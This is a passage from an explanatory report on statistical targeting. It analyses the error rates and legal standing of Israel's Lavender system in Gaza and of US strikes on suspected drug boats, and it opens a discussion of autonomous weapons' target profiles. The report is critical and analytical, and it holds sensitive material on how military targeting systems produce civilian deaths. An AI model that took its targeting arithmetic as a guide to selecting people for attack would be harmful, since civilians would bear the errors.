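| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two unnamed officers | Says it assesses each strike individually |

The military's statements mostly concern its rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be largely true if officers treated a 20-second check as the independent examination that the rules require. But the military's denial that any tool predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which the officer said of his unit, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people still made the final decision. The claims about what happened between the ranking and the bombing are the least certain, because they come only from anonymous officers.

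### What the 10% error measures

If 90% of Lavender's matches were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were wrong matches. That 90% is its precision, whereas SKYNET's designers reported a false alarm rate. If Gaza had 40,000 members of armed groups, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of some 2.26 million other residents, a false alarm rate of about 0.16%.

This false alarm rate is almost the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest, whose precision would have been below 1%. Lavender's precision was much higher because members of armed groups were far more common in Gaza, at about one resident in 60 on this assumption, than al-Qaeda's couriers were in Pakistan. So Lavender's 10% error rate does not make it a thousand times worse than SKYNET's best model, for which analysts reported a false alarm rate of 0.008%. At a false alarm rate of 0.008%, Lavender would have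 wrongly marked only about 180 people in Gaza. Calculating the rate for all residents makes Lavender look better, since most of them were women and children. If a quarter of residents were adult men and all the errors were among them, the false alarm rate for adult men would be about 0.7%.

There is some reason to doubt the 90% figure. If the staff checked 300 names, for example, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% through chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The magazine describes the check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A checker who accepted a policeman or a ministry clerk as "affiliated" would have counted as correct someone who might legally be a civilian. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could also have repeated its mistakes.

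### A phone that changes hands

Lavender's scores are meant to rate people, but much of the evidence behind them comes from phones. Suppose a Hamas fighter gives his phone to his younger brother. The phone's record still contains the fighter's calls to a commander, chat groups and visits to a training site, and Lavender now attributes them to the brother. If it marks him as a militant, Where's Daddy? follows the phone to his home. An officer listens, hears a man's voice and approves the strike.

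B. said that Lavender often misidentified people because a fighter had given his phone to someone else, and that this accounted for most of its mistakes. The voice check would catch the error if the fighter had given the phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to a son, a brother or a stranger. Other mistakes occurred because a person had the same name and nickname as a militant, or used a device that had once belonged to one.

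War makes such errors more common. People lose phones, lend them to relatives who have none, and swap devices when they cannot charge them. Human Rights Watch concluded that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, and that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own to guide a strike.

Displacement could also have raised civilians' scores. On 13 October the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. If Lavender used the features in Sariel's book, the hundreds of thousands of civilians who obeyed would have shown a sign of militancy, a change of address. Developers can correct for this, but only if they notice the change and retrain the model.

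### What counted as a member

One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who rescue people from rubble and fight fires. He objected that this would lead the system to select civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

A civil defence worker talks to police officers, hospitals and local officials, travels to bombed buildings, and answers calls at all hours. If the developers label 100 such people as militants, the model will learn that this pattern is a sign of militancy. It will then give high scores to unlabelled people with similar call patterns, such as ambulance drivers and municipal engineers.

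A sample check may miss the problem if the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who chose the training examples. They would then have confirmed the ambulance driver as a correct match, and the accuracy figure would measure only how often the system's labels matched its users' definition of a member.

B. said that at times during the war the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then returned "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

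### Lowering the threshold

B. also described pressure from above for more targets. "They really shouted at us," he said, and on days when the list ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold does not widen the definition of a target, but it means the army accepts weaker evidence that a person meets it.

The people a lower threshold adds are less likely to be members than those already on the list, provided that the score contains any information at all. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

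| Score | People | Members of an armed wing | Others | Members as a share of this group | Members as a share of everyone at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 70% |
| 70–79 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 45% |

With the threshold at 90, nine matches in ten are right. Lowering it to 70 doubles the number of members on the list, from 9,000 to 18,000, but raises the number of non-members from 1,000 to 22,000. An officer who still relied on the 90% from an earlier sample would expect only 4,000 mistakes among the 40,000 names. Overall, 45% of the names are right, but four-fifths of the newest ones are wrong.

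A fixed daily quota has the same effect, even if no one explicitly decides to accept more errors. If the army attacks 1,000 people a day and starts with the highest scores, about 100 a day are not members during the first ten days. That rises to 500 a day for the next ten days and 800 a day after that. The errors increase because the army has already attacked the people about whom it had good evidence, though the model and the officers' work have not changed.

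The real figures are unknown, and a small reduction in the threshold might add few errors. But an army that changes its threshold has to measure the precision of its list again each time, and separately for the people it has just added. The officers mentioned one sample check, done before the army approved the lists, and none after a change of threshold.

Pressure also affected the tracking systems. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking list on his own initiative. He said this made sense to him at the time but in retrospect seemed a serious decision, and one that nobody senior had made.

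### Members who may not be lawful targets

Even when Lavender correctly identifies a member of Hamas's military wing, whether he is a lawful target depends on the legal test applied. The Israeli military regards any identified member of an organised armed group as a lawful target. Under the ICRC's narrower test, a recruiter or clerk in the same wing would still be a civilian. The officers described the score as a rating of how likely someone is to be an active member, and nothing in their accounts suggests that it distinguishes fighters from members in non-combat roles.

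Membership in Hamas can be hard to define. One officer asked whether people who help the group without a salary, or who once belonged but have left, count as operatives. Legally, the answer depends on what a person does now, but a model trained on years of records may give great weight to what they did before.

Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) cannot tell whether a fighter is out of action, for example because he is wounded. She also argues that checking only the target's sex can never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers did so only occasionally.

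The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each man individually. The 90% figure was an average for a list, and the officer approving a strike on one man had the means to learn more about him. The duty therefore applies even though, as a defender could reply, every method of choosing targets has an error rate and a commander who is 90% sure has less doubt than most soldiers in a firefight. Andersin regards it as unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable.

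In an analysis of Lavender published in June 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak also concluded that it violates international humanitarian law. The title of an interview with them, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), refers to the objection that the harm does not result from a malfunction. An army that uses a list with a known 10% error rate accepts in advance that some of the people on it are civilians, though it does not know which ones.

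Attacking a lawful target at home can also kill other people in the house. Human Rights Watch notes that the law does not forbid attacking a commander at home, but that the attack must still be proportionate. According to an officer called A., who worked in a target operations room, the army applied its allowance for civilian deaths to all junior militants without weighing individual cases. An American general who helped to run the campaign against Islamic State said that the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The Israeli military says that it never makes proportionality assessments by category.

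When the match is wrong, the officer weighs the lives of a family against the advantage of killing a militant who is not there, and everyone who dies is a civilian.

### The case for such tools

The Israeli military argues that its tools make analysts better informed and "less prone to errors" by bringing together sources they might otherwise miss. "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage," it said in a statement that the NZ Herald reprinted. B., who criticised much else, also preferred the statistical method to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, saying that "the machine did it coldly".

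Amy Neustein defended Lavender in an opinion article for Israel National News in September 2026, after the documentary *Naza* renewed the controversy. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argued that Israel could not spend years studying its targets, as the Americans had in Afghanistan, because it had hostages to recover, allies who wanted a shorter war, and enemies on several other fronts. She said that checking everything by hand would have taken too long and might have pushed the army towards less precise methods, and that human analysts have biases too.

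These arguments are strongest for a tool that decides what an analyst looks at first. If a score narrows 10,000 names to the 100 most promising, he has more time for each. Software could also flag reasons not to attack, such as that the voice on a phone has changed, that a man is on a hospital's payroll, or that a family has moved into the building since the last check. Andersin accepts that decision-support systems can reduce civilian harm if states design and use them for that purpose. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that AI could refine targeting, but finds that the evidence from Gaza points to gains in speed more than in accuracy.

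Lack of time is a weaker justification for the short checks than it seems. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 100 officers about a month, working 12 hours a day. That is a lot of work, and an hour may not have been enough to establish someone's role, but it does not seem beyond a large intelligence service at war. One officer defended the short check by saying "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. This is an argument about priorities, and it would be harder to argue that more checking was not feasible.

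Whether the tools reduced errors also depends on what they are compared with. If analysts working by hand would have been wrong about one person in five, they would have misidentified ten people on a list of 50 senior commanders. Lavender made it possible to list 37,000 people, and at half that error rate it would have misidentified 3,700 of them. Neustein compares the tools with a less precise attack on the same junior militants, but the army could also have refrained from attacking them in their homes, as it had in earlier wars.

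### What is known about the dead

In August 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If the ministry's total included all 8,900, about 83% of the dead were civilians.

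The database leaves out militants whom the army killed without identifying them, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share. But the ministry's total is probably also too low, because it omits many of the dead, and correcting it could raise the share. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later called them incorrect without explaining why. Israeli leaders had spoken of one or two civilian deaths for each militant killed. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* that the ministry's count had passed 72,000 by February 2026.

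The 83% covers deaths from every kind of attack, including ground fighting and strikes on senior commanders, so it is not Lavender's error rate. Nobody has published a count of the people who died because of a Lavender score. Even perfect identification could produce such a figure, since a strike that kills one militant and five members of his family has a civilian share of 83%. If the army carried out ten such strikes and chose the wrong man in one of them, 51 of the 60 dead would be civilians, or 85%. In this example, the number of bystanders the army was prepared to kill affects the total much more than the misidentification does. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly treats civilian harm as the combined result of weapons, tactics and casualty limits.

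Some evidence points to attacks on homes. According to United Nations figures cited in the 2024 investigation, 6,120 of the people who died in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to just 1,340 families. These figures fit the officers' account of Where's Daddy?, but they also fit ordinary bombing of a crowded city, and they cannot show which system, if any, selected a particular house.

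### A separate reason for every strike

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Most criticism of Lavender concerns its mistakes, but this argument would apply even if the system made none.

The law of armed conflict applies to each attack individually and sets no limit on the civilian share of all deaths in a war. To justify a strike legally, a military needs a target, and a system that scores a whole population can provide one on almost any street. If the army allows 15 civilian deaths per junior militant and has a list of 37,000, it could in theory kill 555,000 civilians, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding its limit in any single strike. Nothing like this happened, but a limit per strike does little to restrain the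 total when the list is long enough, even if the list contains no errors.

TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article describes an exchange from the first 48 hours of the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly said he did not care about targets and told Halevi to bomb whatever he could. By the 35th day the army had announced 15,000 targets, twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. If the exchange is accurate, a shortage of approved targets was limiting the bombing, and producing targets faster removed that limit.

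It is harder to show that the bombing would have been much smaller without AI. People decided to attack every junior member, to attack them at home, and to accept so many civilian deaths. The officers also said the army destroyed high-rise buildings for "deterrence", which did not depend on anyone's score. A government determined to bomb could perhaps have relaxed its rules for approving targets instead. Still, the score helped the people carrying out the policy, because each officer could see a reason for his own strike and had no reason to look at the total.

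The effect may outlast this war. In June, as states met at the United Nations to discuss military AI, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall if states treat probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment.

### Investigations

The Israeli military says it examines "exceptional incidents" thoroughly. According to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article, by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had gone on trial. No investigation of Lavender itself has become public. The genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice concerns state responsibility, and the court cannot try an officer for approving a list.

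An investigator looking into one bombed house would need the targeted man's score, the threshold in use that day, the evidence that the phone was his, and some record of the 20-second check. The military holds all of this, and RUSI notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the military opens its systems. The families have even less information than Kareem had in his American lawsuit, because they may not know which of the dead the army was trying to kill.

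The army's own records may not show when a system flagged someone wrongly. According to TRT Haber's summary, Ben Daniel writes that the army registered as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after a system had flagged them, so it could no longer detect the system's errors. The American officials who counted adult men in a strike zone as combatants had created the same problem. The intelligence database seems to follow a stricter rule, since it attaches a specific piece of intelligence to each militant the army is sure it killed. The army could compare the two records without revealing anything to outsiders, and this could show how many of the people Lavender flagged were on the list of named operatives. It has not said whether it has tried.

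## United States strikes on suspected drug boats since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard. President Donald Trump said they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation. Many more strikes on suspected drug boats followed, first in the Caribbean and from late October 2025 also in the eastern Pacific. Lavender scored individuals in Gaza, whereas in this campaign the military decides whether to strike a vessel, and the missile kills whoever is aboard.

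By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to a CNN count in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. At least 26 people initially survived. American forces briefly held at least three of them before sending them home, and searchers never found about 23 others, who are probably dead. Other tallies after the latest strike, on 30 November, range from 246 deaths in ABP Live's *6 Killed As US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Boat In Caribbean* (2026) to 250 in Common Dreams' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue 'Murder' Spree*. These counts rely largely on the military's announcements, so they would miss any strike it kept secret.

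### What makes a boat a target

The military has not published its criteria, but its press releases mention some of them. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026) describes a "go-fast vessel operating along established narco-trafficking routes". A go-fast is a small, powerful speedboat. The command, which runs American operations in Latin America, usually adds that intelligence confirmed the boat's part in trafficking. The route alone is weak evidence, because fishermen and people smugglers use the same waters. Identifying a boat as a trafficker's therefore depends mostly on the intelligence, which the government keeps secret.

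Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, described one of the classified briefings lawmakers received in late October 2025 in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*. According to her, officials said they did not need to identify the people on a vessel and only had to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* quotes her as saying the connection could be "as much as three hops away". The list of designated organisations is also secret.

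In phone record analysis, a hop is one contact between two people. If each person had 50 contacts and none overlapped, one gang member would have 125,000 people three hops away. Real contacts overlap a lot, so the true number would be much lower, but in a coastal town where smugglers live it could easily include most of the fishermen. Jacobs did not explain what counts as a hop, and a three-hop link may never be enough for a strike without the route and other intelligence. Still, a link that distant adds almost nothing to the other evidence.

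Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in 2026 that the criteria for striking a boat did not include the presence of narcotics on board.

Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, in *Enemy KIA*, reported that the briefers used the terms "target signature" and "enemy KIA" (killed in action), much as officials had during the earlier signature strikes in Pakistan. The briefers acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, said the military presumes that a vessel is running drugs if it shows certain characteristics. He thought the government might also have more direct information that it was withholding to protect its sources.

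In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are", according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes*. Seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted the opposite in closed briefings. Wilson may have meant that intelligence confirmed the dead were traffickers without establishing their names. Even so, it's difficult to be certain that an unidentified man belongs to a group when the targeting test allows for affiliates of affiliates.

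### How often a suspected drug boat carries drugs

Published Coast Guard figures give a rough estimate of how often suspicion of drug smuggling is correct. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* reports that the Coast Guard stopped 212 boats heading towards the United States on suspicion of drug trafficking between September 2024 and early October 2025. It searched them and found no contraband on 41, so its suspicion had a precision of about 81%.

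If the military were wrong as often as the Coast Guard, about 16 of the 81 vessels it has destroyed carried no drugs, and roughly 50 people died on them. The real numbers could be lower. The Coast Guard can act on weaker suspicion, since a mistake only delays the crew, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also told senators that he knew of multiple strikes the military had called off because of doubt or because a boat did not meet the criteria. But the numbers could also be higher, since a military that doesn't require drugs to be aboard has less reason to check for them.

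The figure also covers only the cargo. Finding cocaine on a boat does not prove that everyone aboard belongs to a cartel, or even knows the cocaine is there.

When the Coast Guard stops the wrong boat, a search reveals the mistake within hours, but a missile destroys both the boat and the evidence. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, made this objection after Colombia released a Colombian survivor for lack of evidence that he was a trafficker. He said Colombia tries thousands of people it catches at sea with cocaine, but strikes leave only bodies. Pentagon officials told lawmakers that they could not meet the burden of proof to hold or try the survivors of an October strike. Jacobs said this had led some people to suspect that the government needed more evidence to detain a man than to kill him. Others thought the government had evidence but would not expose its sources in court to convict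 a minor smuggler.

### If there is an armed conflict

The administration told Congress that the United States has been in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels since the first strike and that the people it kills are "unlawful combatants". It also claims a right of self-defence, arguing that the cartels' drugs have killed thousands of Americans. A classified opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supports the campaign. According to The Intercept's sources, the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because their sale funds the cartels. They also said that the head of the office signed it days after the first strike.

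Under the opinion's theory, the cargo makes the boat a target, just as carrying fuel for an enemy army would make a lorry one. An attacker can destroy the lorry without knowing who is driving it, but must weigh the driver's death, as a civilian loss, against the military advantage. The Pentagon has long counted objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, although many other states require a closer connection with the fighting. The theory seems to be the strongest legal argument for the strikes, since it doesn't require anyone aboard to be a fighter.

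But the legal theory depends on the cargo, so the targeting criteria need to cover it. If Kaine's account is right, the military may attack a boat without having determined that it carries drugs, and the theory does not apply to a boat that carries none. The 41 empty boats that the Coast Guard searched suggest that the military would attack such boats fairly often.

Officials also defend the strikes as attacks on the people aboard. Southern Command told The Intercept that everyone it had killed was "an affiliated member" of a designated organisation who was carrying illicit material on a known route. If a cartel is a party to an armed conflict, its fighters are lawful targets even if nobody knows their names. But carrying cocaine seems to fail the ICRC's test of direct participation, because the drug harms Americans only after others have sold and bought it, and the crew usually carries it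 for pay. Heller also did not think that raising money for an armed group made someone a lawful target.

The United States does not accept all of the ICRC's limits and regards membership of an armed group as enough to make someone a target. Even under that standard, the military has to show that each man was a member. Officials who later received classified briefings on the strike of 2 September said the Pentagon described one person on the boat as a member of a designated organisation and the other ten as "affiliates". Two of the officials had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate, though they found the military's explanations vague.

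If that impression is correct, ten of the 11 may have been civilians even if there is a war, as the administration assumes. The commander would then have had to ask whether killing one gang member and destroying the cargo justified ten civilian deaths. The government avoided that question by calling all 11 "narco-terrorists", as American officials had done when they called everyone at the jirga in Datta Khel a militant.

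Two men survived the September attack and clung to part of the overturned hull. About 45 minutes later Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered another missile, which killed them. According to people who had attended briefings or seen the video, the men waved their arms. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said that he did not regard this as a "two-arm surrender", and a lawmaker said that Bradley's military lawyer had judged the second strike lawful. However, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* protects shipwrecked people because they are helpless, even if they are fighters and have not surrendered. Bradley's reading of the gestures therefore does not determine whether the strike was lawful, and proof that both men were cartel fighters would not help the government.

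### If there is no armed conflict

Most outside lawyers who have commented reject the claim that the United States is at war with the cartels. An armed conflict with a non-state group normally requires an organised group and fighting of a certain intensity. American forces have reported no casualties of their own, and by late 2025 they had not reported taking fire. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Intercept that the facts needed for an armed conflict did not exist and that the people on the boats were civilians with a right to due process.

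Outside armed conflict, human rights law, not the principle of distinction, determines whom a state may kill. It allows killing only when necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Even perfect identification of smugglers would not make the strikes lawful, because a smuggler taking a ton of cocaine to Trinidad poses no such threat and the Coast Guard can arrest him. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, said "murder" is the general term for premeditated killing outside armed conflict.

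In September 2026, Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, found the strikes unlawful and plausibly crimes against humanity, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026). He counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August, and found that the killings were not justified by self-defence, the law of the sea or the treaties on narcotics.

Britain stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considers the US strikes illegal, according to Cohen and colleagues. Latin Times' *Pentagon Watchdog Opens Probe Into U.S. 'Narco Boat' Strikes* cites CNN's report that the senior military lawyer overseeing the operations disagreed with the administration's legal case for the strikes.

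A defender of the strikes could answer that "imminent" means little for a drug that kills its users months after it leaves port, and that the president could reasonably conclude that lesser measures were inadequate because arrests at sea had not ended the trade. This argument depends on the strikes saving lives, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, the Pentagon claimed in September 2026 that illicit traffic at sea had fallen by 60% to 65% in the Caribbean and by nearly half in key areas of the eastern Pacific. The *Washington Post* reported in July that the Drug Enforcement Administration had found no reduction in the cocaine entering the United States and no effect on its price. Both could be true if traffickers have changed their routes. The fentanyl behind many American overdose deaths generally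 comes overland from Mexico, so sinking boats has little effect on it.

Even if the strikes did reduce the drug supply, justifying them as self-defence would require a much broader definition of the term than human rights law accepts. The administration's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that there is a war.

### Who was aboard

The presence of 11 men on the boat struck on 2 September puzzled officials from the start. According to InSight Crime, a think tank that studies organised crime, a go-fast boat usually carries two or three people on a drug run. Extra passengers take up space, use more fuel and could reveal the operation. All 11 men came from San Juan de Unare and nearby Güiria, towns on a poor stretch of the Venezuelan coast. Smugglers take both drugs and people from there to Trinidad.

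At a classified briefing in the autumn of 2025, someone asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett of the Joint Staff whether any of the dead could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. He was conceding only that the military could not rule this out. Special Operations Command said it was unaware of any such allegation. But Bennett's answer is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that American forces had positively identified the dead as members of Tren de Aragua.

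One of the 11 was Luis "Che" Martínez, whom the Associated Press described as a local crime boss who smuggled drugs and people. Venezuelan authorities had jailed him in 2020 after a boat he operated capsized, killing almost 25 people, including two of his sons. His presence could have led American intelligence to the boat. It would also have made the boat more likely to be carrying passengers, because he smuggled people as well as drugs.

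William Baumgartner, a retired rear admiral who used to oversee the Coast Guard's drug interdictions in the region, said the planners seemed not to know what cocaine smuggling looks like. He had expected them to work out how to tell bulk cocaine boats from inter-island boats that mainly carry passengers. The number of people aboard would have helped, and American officers could see it on live video. Most of the later strikes killed between one and four people, so the number aboard the 2 September boat was unusual.

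Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, both Trinidadian, died in a strike on 14 October 2025. A Substack note by a user called Marta repeats the account of Joseph's family that he was going home after months of fishing and farm work in Venezuela. He had reportedly phoned his wife two days before the strike to say he had found a ride. The government has released no evidence against either man. If the family is right, Joseph may have been a passenger on a boat that did carry drugs. In that case, the intelligence about the boat was correct but gave the attackers no information about him. Officials who discussed the September strike also considered that some of the men might have hitched a ride.

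Most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept believed the vessels were involved in some kind of illicit trade and were not ordinary fishing boats, but they said nobody could be sure without stopping and searching them.

The attack on an Ecuadorian fishing boat, *La Negra Francisca Duarte II*, on 17 March 2026 would be the clearest known mistake, if the United States carried it out. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat for three hours that day and cleared it, according to the crew's lawsuit, described in WLRN's *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026). Hours later, two drones set it on fire and badly burned two of the men. All of the crew survived. They say that English speakers on a ship with American flags tied their hands, hooded them and held them for about a day before a Salvadoran ship took them to El Salvador.

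The United States has denied involvement. Rios notes in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike* that the attack is not among those the government acknowledges, and that it used small rotor drones loaded with explosives. By late 2025 most announced strikes had used drones designed to carry Hellfire missiles, according to Cohen and colleagues. Human Rights Watch examined medical records, vessel-tracking data and satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last position, but could not establish who launched the drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026). The inspectors had found no contraband, though the captain admitted that the crew did not match the departure list.

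*Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike, Alleged Subsequent Torture* (Walker, 2026) mentions an August report that this boat and several others were targets of a secret CIA mission separate from the military's campaign. If the report is accurate, the attack is evidence about the CIA's criteria, which nobody has described, and can't be used to estimate how often Southern Command makes mistakes. Another Ecuadorian crew described an almost identical attack nine days later, and a third boat, the *Fiorella*, disappeared in January with its crew.

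The Pentagon's records are unlikely to resolve any of these cases. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the annual count of civilian deaths for 2025 included none from the boat strikes. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials who called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". If the military classifies everyone it kills on a boat as an enemy combatant, its recorded error rate will be zero even if some of the dead were civilians.

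### The inspector general's evaluation

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating the strikes on its own initiative. Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that, according to a letter of 11 May, the aim is to determine whether the department followed its six-phase joint targeting cycle. The phases are setting the commander's objectives, choosing and prioritising targets, matching weapons to them, obtaining the commander's decision, carrying out the attack and assessing the results.

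The inspector general has not announced any plan to examine whether the strikes are lawful. Southern Command could have followed all six phases of the targeting cycle and still killed people unlawfully, because the cycle assumes that the objective is legitimate. The evaluation could still be useful because inspectors examining how the command chose its targets would see the intelligence on each boat and could compare it with the criteria, which outsiders cannot do. Gokmen (2026) cautioned in *Pentagon to evaluate US strikes on alleged drug boats* that the evaluation's full scope was unclear. The inspector general's office gave no timetable and does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

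According to The Daily Beast, a quarterly report to Congress from the lead inspector general said that Southern Command paused the strikes in late June to evaluate its procedures and to help Venezuela after an earthquake. The command resumed them in August under revised guidance "to enhance positive identification" of designated groups' vessels, but refused to explain what had changed. The revision suggests that the earlier method of identifying vessels had weaknesses, although a routine review could produce the same wording. The guidance concerns vessels, and there is no sign that the military now has to identify the people aboard. *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same month that a new task force had replaced the original operation, Southern Spear.

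Congress has not stopped the campaign. Resolutions to limit the president's war powers failed. In November 2026, House Republicans blocked, by 211 votes to 204, articles of impeachment against Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that cited the strikes. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Finucane has urged them to end the strikes.

### The lawsuits

Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister sued the government for wrongful death in a federal court in Massachusetts in January 2026. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights represent them. The government announces and publicly defends the strikes in this campaign, so it would have trouble denying responsibility. This gives the plaintiffs an advantage over Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist who could not show that an American missile had been meant for him in Syria.

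The Ecuadorian fishermen filed their case, *Flores Franco v. United States*, in Pittsburgh on 16 November 2026. They want damages and an order to stop such strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Their position is closer to Kareem's, because they must first prove that the United States attacked them. Unlike him, they say they met their attackers afterwards. One of the burned men claims that personnel showed him a drawing of the strike on a blackboard.

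The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026) predicts that the government will argue that military action is a matter for the president and Congress, not judges. The fishermen rely on admiralty law, the law of the sea as American courts apply it, under which the government has consented to be sued over some kinds of harm. The court must decide whether that consent covers a drone attack. On 21 November no hearing date was known, and neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling on whether the strikes are lawful. Rios also reports that the fishermen's American lawyer, Daniel Kovalik, had earlier filed a case over a strike that presumably killed a Colombian fisherman, although other reports count only the two lawsuits.

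## Weapons that strike on a sensor profile

In the boat campaign, an officer decides whether to strike each vessel. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored pattern, called a target profile, without anyone judging the match.

Such weapons have existed for a long time, and some are simple. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC includes landmines and the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who could intervene. The ICRC warns that militaries are now widening the range of both targets and locations.

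### How a profile stands in for a target

*Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for the British group Article 36, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew fires at coordinates where someone believes, perhaps wrongly, that the enemy is, and the shell doesn't have to recognise anything. A weapon that attacks a "what" needs a description of its target in terms its sensors can measure, because its user does not know exactly where or when it will strike.

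A weapon's target description can include only what its sensor can detect. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. Its designers intended it for soldiers, but a child or a cow will also set it off. A mine with a limit of 150 kilograms is an anti-vehicle mine, which most people on foot will not set off, but a bus can trigger it just as an army lorry can. A weapon triggered by the sound of one particular warship could be much more selective.

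A profile is a proxy, with a false alarm rate and a miss rate like any other signature. A narrow profile misses targets that sound or look slightly unusual, and a broad one matches things that nobody meant to attack. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If a valley contains 30 running engines, three of them in tanks, and the weapon is equally likely to pick any of them, it has a one in ten chance of hitting a tank. The commander therefore has to find out separately how many civilian vehicles are there.

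The commander also has to know that civilian vehicles match the target profile. Moyes points out that testers could try such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, which would be true but useless for judging the risk. He wants testers to find out everything that can set the weapon off.

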